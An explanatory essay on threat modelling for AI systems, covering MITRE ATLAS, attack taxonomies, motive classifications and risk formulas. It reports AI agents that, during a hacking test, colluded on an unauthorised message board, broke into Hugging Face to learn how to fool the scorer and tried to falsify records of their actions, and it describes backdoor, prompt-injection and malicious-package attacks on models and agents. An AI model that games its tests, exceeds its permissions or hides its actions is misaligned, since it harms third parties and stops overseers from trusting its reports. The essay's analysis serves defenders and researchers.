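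The ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 84 and 42, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI. The number of techniques rose 27% in about two months, which probably reflects MITRE's cataloguing more than a surge in attacks. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so any count is soon out of date, and a threat model based on ATLAS should record which version the team used.

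Many of the additions concern AI agents. MITRE worked on the first set with Zenity, and Cunningham and Dotter report further work with members that include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. This phase helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The team also wrote scripts that let defenders rehearse an attack, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

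ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. An attacker may also use AI against an ordinary system, and ATT&CK is expanding to cover such cases. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. The agent that pressured an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests was an AI system attacking a software project, so much of its behaviour would fit ATT&CK better than ATLAS. A technique name from either catalogue would not show that no person had ordered the attack.

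### Starting from assets instead of known attacks

A team that uses ATLAS usually picks an attack and works through its steps, checking whether its own product would allow each one. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, argue that this approach scales badly. The team has to examine the product again for every attack, and research on such attacks is growing fast. Vassilev and colleagues mention more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The team also needs to inspect every part of the system, which it can't do if it bought the model from another company.

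Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that a team start from the product's assets, examining each one once and recording what an attacker could do to it. To make this record precise, the researchers divide confidentiality into four degrees of reading. An attacker may see all of an asset, see part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or only observe when the system uses it. They divide integrity into four degrees of writing: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing the asset indirectly, and contributing to it. Availability remains a single capability, withholding the asset from those who need it.

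To contribute to an asset means to add something to it without being able to read the rest. A caller to the clinic contributes to the model's input without seeing the company's instructions to the model, which is enough for prompt injection. Full control of one component usually gives an attacker a weaker capability over the whole.

The team also needs a library of known attacks, each broken down into the minimum capabilities it requires. An attack is feasible if every requirement matches something an attacker could gain, and a stronger capability satisfies a weaker requirement. A backdoor attack, for example, trains a model to react to a secret trigger. It has two requirements:

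- The attacker can contribute to the training data, in order to plant the trigger.
- The attacker can make limited changes to the model's inputs, in order to use the trigger later.

Suppose the call company trains new versions of its model on callers' recordings. A fraudster could phone a bank many times about his own account, pass the identity check honestly, and use the same odd phrase on each call. If the model learns to associate the phrase with a verified caller, he can then phone about somebody else's account, say the phrase, and hope that the summary records him as verified. It is unclear how many calls this would take. If the company deletes its recordings without training on them, callers can't contribute to the training data, and this attack isn't possible.

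The founders' plans can therefore determine whether an attack is feasible, even though they have little effect on the routes. This backdoor depends on their plan to train on the recordings, and founders who kept an archive only to sell it wouldn't expose the model to this attack.

The team writes down what it assumes about components from outside, and why. It might trust a widely used model from a large company more than one uploaded by an anonymous account. Stating these reasons is better than leaving them unstated, but a good reputation is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a particular file.

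Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also apply the method to a hypothetical AI agent that writes and tests programs in the language Rust. A company's programs often use private packages of code that it keeps on its own server. An attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name on the public server, then gets the agent to add that name to a project without specifying a server. The build tool checks the public server first and runs the attacker's code. The agent needs permission to edit project files and build programs, and neither permission seems dangerous on its own, but the combination makes the attack possible. The proposed defences include requiring a person to approve any change to the list of packages.

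The asset-first method still depends on known attacks, because the team compares its findings with a library of them. It can reveal an obvious danger without the library, such as a flaw that lets an outsider read the whole training set, but it won't identify a combination that nobody has described. The team must also keep separate records for different attackers. If it pools what a caller could do with what an engineer could do, it may flag attacks that would require the two to conspire. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues support their case with worked examples, not with a trial comparing a team using ATLAS with one using their method. They recommend using both together.

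### A taxonomy that fitted every incident

ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy both concentrate on attacks, so they omit much of what goes wrong with AI. Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) proposes nine wider domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Drift means a model gets worse as the world changes. Huwyler links each domain to types of business loss, so that a company can estimate how much money to set aside.

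To test the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents dating from 30 May to 17 November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. All of them fitted the taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for seven (5%). The other six domains accounted for the remaining nine.

Fitting every incident is an easy test to pass, since a taxonomy whose only category was "something went wrong with an AI system" would also score 100%. Huwyler's misuse domain is nearly as broad. It covers any use of AI for unintended, unethical or malicious purposes, including both a criminal making a deepfake and an office worker using a chatbot without the employer's approval. An employer could deal with the office worker by offering an approved chatbot, but that would do nothing about the criminal.

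The domains also overlap. "Poisoned ML libraries" appear under poisoning, but a library from an outside supplier would fit equally well under supply chain. Model extraction comes under both adversarial inputs and theft of intellectual property. Two people could therefore classify many incidents differently, and Huwyler reports no check of whether a second person would have chosen the same domains. Even an agreement rate would need careful interpretation, because with 61% of cases in one domain and 27% in another, two people who assigned labels at random in the reported proportions would agree about 45% of the time.

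The data also has problems. Huwyler used the same database to rank the threats within each domain, so the incidents were not a fully independent test. The paper's method section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, but the results cover less than six months and put misuse first. Huwyler suggests that bias and drift are rare in the results because companies seldom disclose such internal failures. This is plausible, and it would mean that the percentages depend more on what people report than on how often each failure occurs.

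A harder test would have at least two people separately classify incidents that happened after the taxonomy was final. It would also check whether incidents in the same domain call for similar defences. Since Huwyler wants to help companies estimate losses, the most relevant evidence would be that companies make better estimates with the taxonomy than without it.

Even an accurate estimate would cover only the company's own losses, such as regulatory fines and lost customers. It would leave out a patient's losses if a fraudster used leaked call summaries to empty their bank account.

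## Accident, malice and AI systems with aims of their own

Suppose a patient has an allergic reaction because the call product left an allergy out of a summary. The model may have dropped the allergy by itself, or a resentful engineer may have trained it to. The summary and the harm look the same in both cases. Intent, meaning whether someone caused the harm deliberately, is therefore a separate question from how the harm happened and what it damaged.

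AI researchers usually treat unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate harm as a security problem. The two need different defences because only an attacker reacts to what the defender does. If the company tests its summaries for missing allergies and fixes an accidental fault, the fault won't move elsewhere in response. But the engineer could read the test plan and make the system omit an allergy that the plan doesn't cover.

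Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *Unethical Research* that security researchers publish attacks as well as defences. In AI safety, Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of hundreds of proposals for building a safe machine but of nothing on how someone would design a malevolent one.

Many harms involve both accident and malice. For example, a burglar may deliberately enter a pharmacy through a door that someone left with a faulty lock by mistake. Because the burglar exploits an accident, fixing the lock is as much a safety measure as a security one.

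### Yampolskiy's matrix

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by stage, before or after deployment, and by four causes. Three are external: someone's deliberate act, a mistake, or the system's environment. The fourth is internal and covers changes the system makes to itself. The table gives one of Yampolskiy's examples for each combination.

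| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military develops a cyberweapon | A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that ignore human safety | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Someone obtains a complete AI program from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory |
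| Independently | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals | A system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

Some of these are far-fetched, and Yampolskiy calls the cosmic ray statistically very unlikely. He also accepts that many problems fit more than one category. The missing allergy is one of them, because the fault arose in training, but he also lists undetected bugs under "after deployment", since that is when they do harm. For systems that improve themselves, he says the boundary between the two stages is very blurry.

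Yampolskiy's strangest choice is to classify two hypothetical AI systems as dangerous "by mistake" even though they do exactly what their designers wanted. The Islamic State builds one to enforce its religious law, and Western designers build the other to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's system malevolent. His matrix has no category for a system that works as planned and is dangerous because of the plan, unless the designers also meant harm.

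### Whether deliberate design is the worst case

Yampolskiy's main argument is that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety. He reasons that someone who designs a dangerous system on purpose can include every other kind of fault in it, so such systems must be the most dangerous kind of AI and the hardest to defend against.

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let *A* be the set of dangerous systems that could arise by accident, *D* the set that a malicious designer could build, and *h*(*s*) the harm that system *s* would do. If *D* contains everything in *A*, then the worst system in *D* is at least as harmful as the worst in *A*:

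max *h*(*s*) over *D* ≥ max *h*(*s*) over *A*

This inequality compares only the worst cases, and it allows them to be equal. It doesn't account for how likely each one is. If malicious design has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 million of damage, the expected loss is £100,000 a year. An accident with a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing £20 million of damage has an expected loss of £400,000 a year, so it is the larger risk even though it would do less damage.

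*D* also probably doesn't contain everything in *A*. A malicious designer can include only the faults they know how to produce, and perhaps nobody knows why the call model drops one allergy in a thousand. A designer's resources also limit which faults they can produce. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build malevolent AI, from militaries to doomsday cults, and say that their competence would vary. A cult may have worse intentions than a leading AI company, but the company can make mistakes with far more powerful systems.

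The claim about defence has better support, since a malicious designer can study the defences and work around them. But the system in the last box of the matrix, which behaves well until its tests are over, might also adapt to the defences, and that would make it hard to stop even if nobody designed it to be an opponent.

Calling deliberate danger the "most important" research problem is a further claim, because importance also depends on how much research could help. Yampolskiy thinks that once AI is widespread, people could do little about deliberately dangerous systems, and that little will change until building them is a crime. If he is right, that could be a reason to leave malice to lawmakers and put technical effort into accidents, where it would achieve more. Critics say that accidental dangers depend on how engineers build the system and may never appear. Yampolskiy's reply, that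 deliberate dangers don't depend on anyone's carelessness, is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that they are the most important problem.

Incident records partly support his concern about malice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative applied an automated classifier to the reports in the AI Incident Database, which Huwyler also used, and labelled about half of them intentional. This proportion rose every year from 2021 to 2025. But only 2% of the incidents happened before deployment, and most of the incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people. These look more like misuse of finished products than the design of malevolent AI. However, a tool built for fraud would still count as "after deployment" once a fraudster used it, so the 2% figure doesn't show how common malicious design is.

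Like Huwyler's percentages, these figures depend on what people choose to report. The initiative says the classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The categories behind those labels began as Yampolskiy's matrix. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected lists of AI risks and tried to sort every entry using his boxes. Whenever entries didn't fit, they revised the boxes, and after three rounds they had three separate questions:

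- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause the risk by a decision or action?
- **Intent:** was the outcome expected or unexpected, given the goal that the entity was pursuing?
- **Timing:** did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer for risks that are mixed or unclear. The new taxonomy improves on Yampolskiy's matrix mainly by separating entity from intent. The matrix has one box for what an AI system does independently, whereas the taxonomy separates harm that an AI system causes unexpectedly from harm that is an expected result of its pursuing a goal.

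The March 2026 edition draws on 74 documents, which contain 1,725 risks. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of them:

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI system, 42% | Human, 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | About 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

These percentages describe what people have written about, not how often anything happens. A risk that appears in ten documents counts ten times. Slattery and colleagues didn't measure likelihood or severity, so a likely disaster counts the same as a remote one. One researcher coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would classify new risks the same way.

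The entries are split evenly between intentional and unintentional harm, which suggests that neither malice nor accidents dominate the literature. But in 30% of the entries, it is unclear whether anyone would have expected the harm.

"Expected" is also a broader test than malice. Founders who sell their archive to an advertiser may wish the patients no harm, but they can expect the loss of privacy, so it counts as intentional. The missing allergy is unintentional if the company had no idea that its model dropped allergies. If the company measured an error rate of one in a thousand and released the product anyway, the omissions were expected, and under a strict reading of the definition they were intentional. The company's responsibility differs between these two cases, even though the patient's injury and the technical repair are the same.

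### Harms that nobody intends

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out what they called structural risks, which arise from how AI changes people's incentives and circumstances.

Two companies might sell clinics products that summarise calls, and both might pay staff to check a sample of the summaries. The checks add 10p to the price of each call. If one company drops them, clinics on tight budgets will switch to it, so the other company drops them too. Neither company wanted more summaries to leave out allergies. Both might prefer a market in which everyone checks, but neither can restore the checks alone without losing customers.

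The next time the model misses an allergy, the clinic can correctly call the mistake an accident rather than malice. But that answer leads the clinic to demand a better model, when the larger problem is that no company can afford to look for errors. A rule requiring every company to check for them would help more.

A defender of the usual line could reply that a structure consists of people's decisions, and that we can classify each one. Both companies chose to drop the checks, and both could foresee the result. The taxonomy can record those choices as human and either intentional or unintentional, and a risk with no clear cause as "other". Slattery and colleagues' second taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm and includes headings for competition between developers, failures of governance, and interactions among several AI systems.

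That reply answers the complaint that structural risks have no place in the classification, but not the complaint about remedies. Labelling each company's decision still won't reveal that one company's choice forced the other's, so an analyst has to look at the two decisions together. Only 7% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected cover risks from this kind of interaction between AI systems.

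### Ngo's case against the split

Researchers commonly divide AI risks into misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users don't want. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping this division, though he presents the talk as a provocation.

Ngo's argument starts from AI agents. When AI was only a tool, a person who misused it had to carry out most of the harmful plan. A person can misuse an agent by giving it an instruction, and the agent may then do what a misaligned agent would have done unprompted. The two cases differ only in whether a person gave the instruction, and Ngo doubts that this difference should decide how people classify threats.

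He supports this with pairs of technical problems that he considers nearly the same:

| Problem in misalignment | Similar problem in misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI system does | Monitoring what users do with it |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to another policy | Detecting a backdoor that an attacker has planted |
| Stopping one AI system from sending another a hidden message that makes it misbehave | Stopping a person from sending a message that makes it misbehave |

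Ngo also argues that the division is of little use to governments, because who is involved matters more. People who worry about terrorists building biological weapons often want to restrict open AI models. Someone who worries mainly about states, which have also built such weapons, might want more open models to help everyone else defend themselves, since a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. A misaligned system on one isolated server is also a different problem from the same system running throughout a major military.

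Ngo suggests replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. In his view, defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, and may be unable to find out.

He is most convincing about an attack in progress. When AISI's test agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer would have been right to refuse it whether it came from a criminal, an agent working for a criminal, or an agent acting by itself.

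The right response to an attack by an AI agent depends on whether a person ordered it. If a criminal gave the order, the police can arrest them and the company can close their account. If the agent acted without an order, there may be nobody to arrest, and every copy of the model may have the same tendency, so the developer has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. A company that doesn't check whether someone gave the order could ban an innocent user and leave the faulty model running.

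The idea of a coalition also covers fewer cases than the categories it would replace. A model that forgets an allergy isn't grabbing power, and neither is a fraudster who uses AI to empty one bank account. Deciding what counts as "illegitimate" also takes judgement, as Yampolskiy's example of the two states' enforcement systems shows. Ngo admits that he has no clear way to classify coalitions beyond a scale from small groups to large ones.

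### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

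The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't produce the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board. About 700 joined the attack.

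The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way.

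They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't examine the records, so an agent could have passed simply by submitting the flag.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model go through the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
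| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a main reason. For about 60% it was to understand the scorer or see its code, and for about 30% it was to get solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

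The table also needs caution because GPT-5.6 Sol assigned its labels and the investigators didn't have time to inspect them in detail. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't run. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

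The incident fits the classifications badly. In Yampolskiy's matrix, OpenAI's impossible tasks belong under "by mistake", while "independently" strictly means that a system changed itself, which isn't what drove the attack. The MIT taxonomy fits better. The entity is an AI system, and the outcome counts as expected because agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The timing is unclear because the attack happened during a test, but one of the two models had already been released publicly. Whether the agents were a misaligned coalition depends on whether taking over another company's computers to pass a test counts as grabbing power.

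### Three readings of an agent's motive

A person's motive is the reason they want a certain effect, such as profit or revenge. Saying that an agent attacked Hugging Face "to learn about the scorer" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

On one reading, a motive is a description that predicts what the agent will do. People reason this way when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, without having to believe that it has feelings about the queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Under it, one description is better than another if it predicts behaviour better. If the agents had wanted only the correct flags, we would expect them to have stopped once they could generate them. They went on investigating the scorer, as we would expect if they wanted a pass from it and thought it would check their methods.

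To predict everything the agents did, we have to assume that they wanted to help the group as well as to pass, and that some cared more about helping than others did. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but help the others learn more about the scorer. Several of these volunteers had little to lose because they already thought they had failed. At least one still had a very large budget for further work, but gave it up after other agents pressed it to. Another agent weighed the risk to its own task against the likely benefit and cancelled its experiment.

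Anyone can make this reading fit by adding motives after the event, so a better test would be to run the same agents again and tell them that the scorer ignores their methods. If they submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, the original explanation would look strong. The investigators couldn't run this test on the main model because they had no access to it.

"Motive" can also mean an objective that training instilled in the model. Developers reward a model for certain results, such as passing tests, and it may come to pursue those results in ways the developers never intended. Training could therefore explain why the agents had the motives they did. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted one another's assignments so readily. This is only a suggestion, because the investigation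 did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Testing it would require access to the model and its training data. METR wants outside experts to have both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The article also reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Researchers have also varied a model's training in experiments and observed what changed.

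On the third reading, the motive is the reason the model states in its reasoning, the text it writes before it acts. All the numbers in the table are based on these stated reasons. Such text is unusually direct evidence, since investigators rarely have a written record of a burglar's thoughts. It is also somewhat more believable because the agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning.

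But an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them and seemed to hope they would find something useful. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", which could be its reason or an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

Stated ethical concerns had mixed effects. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another refused because it considered the email social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea, apparently because of this objection. Far more often, agents remarked that the attack was outside their task and carried on, so their stated doubts did not reliably predict their behaviour.

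What a developer should fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents were only trying to pass an impossible test, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks and expect much less of this behaviour. If training had given them a general habit of joining whatever other agents were doing, the same habit could appear in ordinary office work, where there is no scorer to fool.

The same problem could arise with the later version of the call product, which books appointments. Suppose the company trains it to maximise completed bookings, and it starts booking patients who only asked about opening hours. A clinic can see the pattern and predict that it will continue. The company can also read the model's reasoning, which might include the claim that the patients sounded interested. The company would have to train another version with a different target and compare the two to find out whether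 the bookings target caused the behaviour.

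## Why attackers attack: classifying motives

The call company can retrain its model to test an explanation of why the model books patients who only asked about opening hours, but it can't run a similar test on a hacker. To judge why someone might attack, a security team has to reason from the kinds of people who attack systems like its own. Security specialists have drawn up lists of motives to help.

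A motive is different from a goal, an intent or an incentive. Suppose a clerk at a clinic copies 500 call summaries and sells them to a fraudster for £2,000. The clerk's goal is a breach of confidentiality, and the intent is clear because the clerk copied the files deliberately. The motive may be to pay off a debt. The fraudster's offer is an incentive because it is part of the clerk's situation and rewards the act. Every clerk in the building may have received the same offer, and most would have refused it.

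The clinic can reduce an incentive without knowing anyone's motive. For example, a fraudster will pay less for the summaries if the clinic hides the account numbers in them. But that wouldn't stop a clerk who wants revenge on the manager from posting the summaries online for free.

### Intel's ten motives

Intel's 2007 taxonomy of attackers left out motive because its analysts believed that an attack for fame and an attack for money called for the same defences. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that the analysts changed their minds once they began using the taxonomy to assess risks. They started with four motives, hoping that each type of attacker would match just one, and ended up with ten.

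The list later became part of STIX 2.1, a common format for sharing information about threats, which the standards body OASIS (2021) published in June 2021. STIX renames "disgruntlement" to "revenge" and "personal financial gain" to "personal gain". The meanings in this table follow OASIS's (2025) draft correction to the standard, and the examples apply them to the call product.

| Motive | Meaning | Example |
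|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Causing harm without meaning to | An overworked clerk emails a summary to the wrong patient |
| Coercion | Acting for someone else out of fear | A blackmailer forces an engineer to copy the weights |
| Dominance | Asserting power over someone | A hacker shuts down the service to bully the company |
| Ideology | Acting on beliefs or political loyalty | An opponent of AI in medicine corrupts the summaries |
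| Notoriety | Seeking fame or prestige | A hacker posts a politician's diagnosis and signs the post |
| Organisational gain | Seeking an advantage over a competitor | A rival company steals the model |
| Personal gain | Seeking money for oneself | A clerk sells the summaries |
| Personal satisfaction | Seeking thrills or satisfying curiosity | A receptionist reads a celebrity's summaries |
| Revenge | Avenging a perceived wrong | A sacked engineer deletes the files |
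| Unpredictable | Acting for no reason that anyone can identify | A stranger destroys a server, and nobody can work out why |

An earlier version of the format used a different list, STIX Project's *MotivationVocab 1.1*. It has eight kinds of ideology, including environmental, religious and nationalist, along with ego, financial, military, opportunistic and political motives. The detail on ideology helps to distinguish an environmental campaigner, who might object to the company's data centre, from a freedom of information campaigner, who might publish its documents. But the list has no entry for revenge or coercion, so there is no obvious label for the sacked engineer or the blackmailed one. It also includes "opportunistic", which describes how an attacker picks a target rather than why they attack.

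Some of the ten newer entries aren't motives in the ordinary sense either. "Accidental" means no harmful intent, which Casey accepts. "Unpredictable" describes the defender's surprise. One of Casey's examples of an unpredictable attacker is a small anarchist group that began shooting at nanotechnology scientists in 2012, believing that they were developing implants to let governments monitor people's thoughts. The group's motive was ideological and fairly clear, but security managers had expected attacks on chief executives and hadn't thought to protect the scientists.

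The categories also overlap. Casey's other example of an unpredictable attacker is the man who shot President Reagan in 1981, hoping to win the love of an actress. Yet Casey puts most crimes of passion, including those committed out of love, under personal satisfaction. He puts hacking and vandalism under dominance, but OASIS defines a hacker as someone who tends to break into networks for the thrill or the challenge, which sounds like personal satisfaction. None of the ten categories easily fits an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems to pass a test.

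### Organisations and their members

A criminal gang may attack a hospital to make money, while the programmer who writes the malicious code may work for a salary or because the gang has threatened his family. Casey says Intel's team was surprised by how much this difference mattered. The organisation's motive largely determines whom it attacks, but the individual's motive strongly influences what the attack is like. He suggests this may be why earlier attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motive had failed.

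Intel records several motives for each type of attacker. The "defining" motive is the main one for the type, and a "co-motivation" can matter about as much. The "binding" motive brings a person into the organisation, and the "personal" motive drives that person to carry out an attack. For mobsters, the defining motive is organisational gain, with dominance as a co-motivation because gangs need to intimidate their rivals. A mobster's personal motive may be money or coercion.

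Casey assigns motives to 18 types of attacker. Ideology is the defining motive for five, including terrorists and government spies. Organisational gain defines four, personal financial gain three and dominance three, while disgruntlement, notoriety and unpredictability define one each. These counts don't measure how common each motive is, because each type counts once regardless of how many attackers belong to it.

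Personal motives make it harder to predict an attacker's behaviour from the type of attacker. A government spy may act from ideology, for money or for personal satisfaction, and an ideological spy might refuse a bribe that a spy motivated by money would accept. A defender who knows only that a foreign government is interested in the company's model doesn't know which motive to expect, and the government may employ spies with each of them.

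### Formulas for threat and risk

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the relation between what an enemy can do and what it wants to do as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

The formula multiplies capability by intent, so a country with a huge army but no wish to attack scores zero, as does a hostile country with no means of attacking. The formula describes how threatened somebody feels, which may differ from how much danger they are in. It also requires a number for intent, which has no natural unit. If an analyst gives a rival 8 for capability and 3 for intent, the score of 24 is useful only for comparison with other scores on the same scale. A call model that omits allergies without harmful intent would also score zero.

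Security analysts often use another formula for risk:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here, threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The pharmacy's 2% annual chance of burglary could break down into a 10% chance that someone tries and a 20% chance that they get in. Multiplying these two chances by the £50,000 loss gives the same £1,000 a year as before. Motive affects threat, because the chance that someone tries depends on who would want to.

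In 2008 the risk analyst Cox objected that attackers choose their targets in response to defences. A burglar who sees a new lock on the pharmacy's front door, for example, may try the back. The threat therefore depends partly on the vulnerability, and analysts can go wrong if they estimate the two separately.

### A thief and a saboteur

An invented example shows how motive and defences interact. The call company has a bank account holding £10,000 and an archive of recordings. A thief could sell the archive for only £1,000, but losing it would cost the company £60,000 in compensation and lost business. An attack on the account has a 0.4 chance of success, and an attack on the archive 0.2.

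| | Account | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's expected gain from an attack | 0.4 × £10,000 = £4,000 | 0.2 × £1,000 = £200 |
| Company's expected loss from an attack | 0.4 × £10,000 = £4,000 | 0.2 × £60,000 = £12,000 |

A thief and a saboteur with the same skills, facing the same defences, attack different assets. The thief attacks the account because it offers the largest gain, while the saboteur attacks the archive because that does the most damage. A security team that knew only their abilities couldn't predict which asset each would choose.

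Suppose the company can afford to halve the chance of success against one asset. Protecting the account saves £2,000 if the attacker is a thief and nothing if the attacker is a saboteur. Protecting the archive saves £6,000 against a saboteur and nothing against a thief. If *p* is the probability that the attacker is a thief, protecting the account is the better choice only when:

2,000*p* > 6,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.75

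The company can be uncertain about the attacker's motive, as long as it can judge whether a thief is more than three times as likely as a saboteur.

Cox's objection matters if the company does more to protect the archive. Suppose it reduces the chance of a successful attack there to 0.05. If the saboteur kept attacking the archive, the expected loss would fall to £3,000. But the saboteur can now expect to do more damage by emptying the account, so the expected loss is £4,000, and further spending on the archive won't reduce it.

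Better protection can make things worse. If the company reduces the chance of success against the account to 0.01, a thief's expected gain falls to £100, less than the £200 expected from the archive. A thief who switched to the archive would cost the company £12,000 on average, three times the original loss. In practice, a thief with so little to gain would probably rob somebody else. Attacks also take time and money, and an attacker rarely knows the chance of success. The example only shows that a defender who ignores what the attacker wants can shift an attack to a more damaging target.

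### Disguised motives and mixed ones

Attackers can hide their motives. The malware NotPetya looked like extortion, but its makers built it to destroy. OASIS lists ransomware and wipers as separate types of malicious software. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the codes to unlock them, while a wiper is mainly meant to delete files. A victim who mistakes a wiper for ransomware may pay and recover nothing.

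A demand for money is therefore weak evidence that an attacker wants money. The evidence would be stronger if earlier victims had paid and got their files back. Before an attack, the motive matters less, because a clinic with a secure backup of its files can recover in either case.

Another difficulty appears in American law, which separates economic espionage from trade-secret theft by whom the thief means to benefit. An engineer who copies the call company's weights for money could be committing espionage if the aim is to help a foreign government, or trade-secret theft if it is to help a rival company. The legal distinction is closer to what Casey calls the organisation's motive than to the individual's.

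Even the intended beneficiary can be hard to identify. Suppose the engineer plans to start a company abroad with a government grant. The engineer, the new company and the government could all benefit, and a prosecutor would have to show which benefit the engineer intended. The company that owns the weights needs much the same protection whatever the engineer plans to do with them. It should limit who can copy the file and watch for unusual transfers.

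### The case for describing only what attackers can do

That last example supports Intel's original view that motive makes no difference to defence. A software update that fixes a flaw keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. None of Shostack's four questions is about who might attack or why, and a team can use them to find and fix many weaknesses without discussing motive.

Motive is also hard to measure. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, cite earlier work which found that nobody had a way to quantify the motivation of people who use AI to attack. They measure effort instead. For each step of an attack, from researching the target to exploiting a flaw, their method asks up to three yes-or-no questions:

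- Is there a ready-made AI tool for this step?
- If not, is there data for training one?
- If not, is there an automatic way to produce the data?

A yes to the first question gives a score of 0, to the second 1, and to the third 2. If every answer is no, the score is 3. A flaw's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, so a single easy step is enough to make it 0. For example, a flaw that let attackers send database commands through the login page of some help-desk software scored 0. The researchers acknowledge that their design choices still need testing against real cases.

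The questions are easier to answer than any question about what an attacker wants. But the score depends only on the flaw, so a school and a bank running the same software would get the same score, even though the bank probably attracts many more thieves.

### RAND's five tiers

RAND's report on stealing model weights sorts attacks into five tiers by the resources and abilities behind them:

| Tier | Typical operation |
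|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional attacks, such as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies or disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 a year |
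| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The tiers suit RAND's report because it covers only the theft of weights. The attacker's goal is fixed, so a developer mainly needs to know how strong an attack its defences must withstand. The developer can decide that without knowing whether the thief would sell the weights, use them or give them away.

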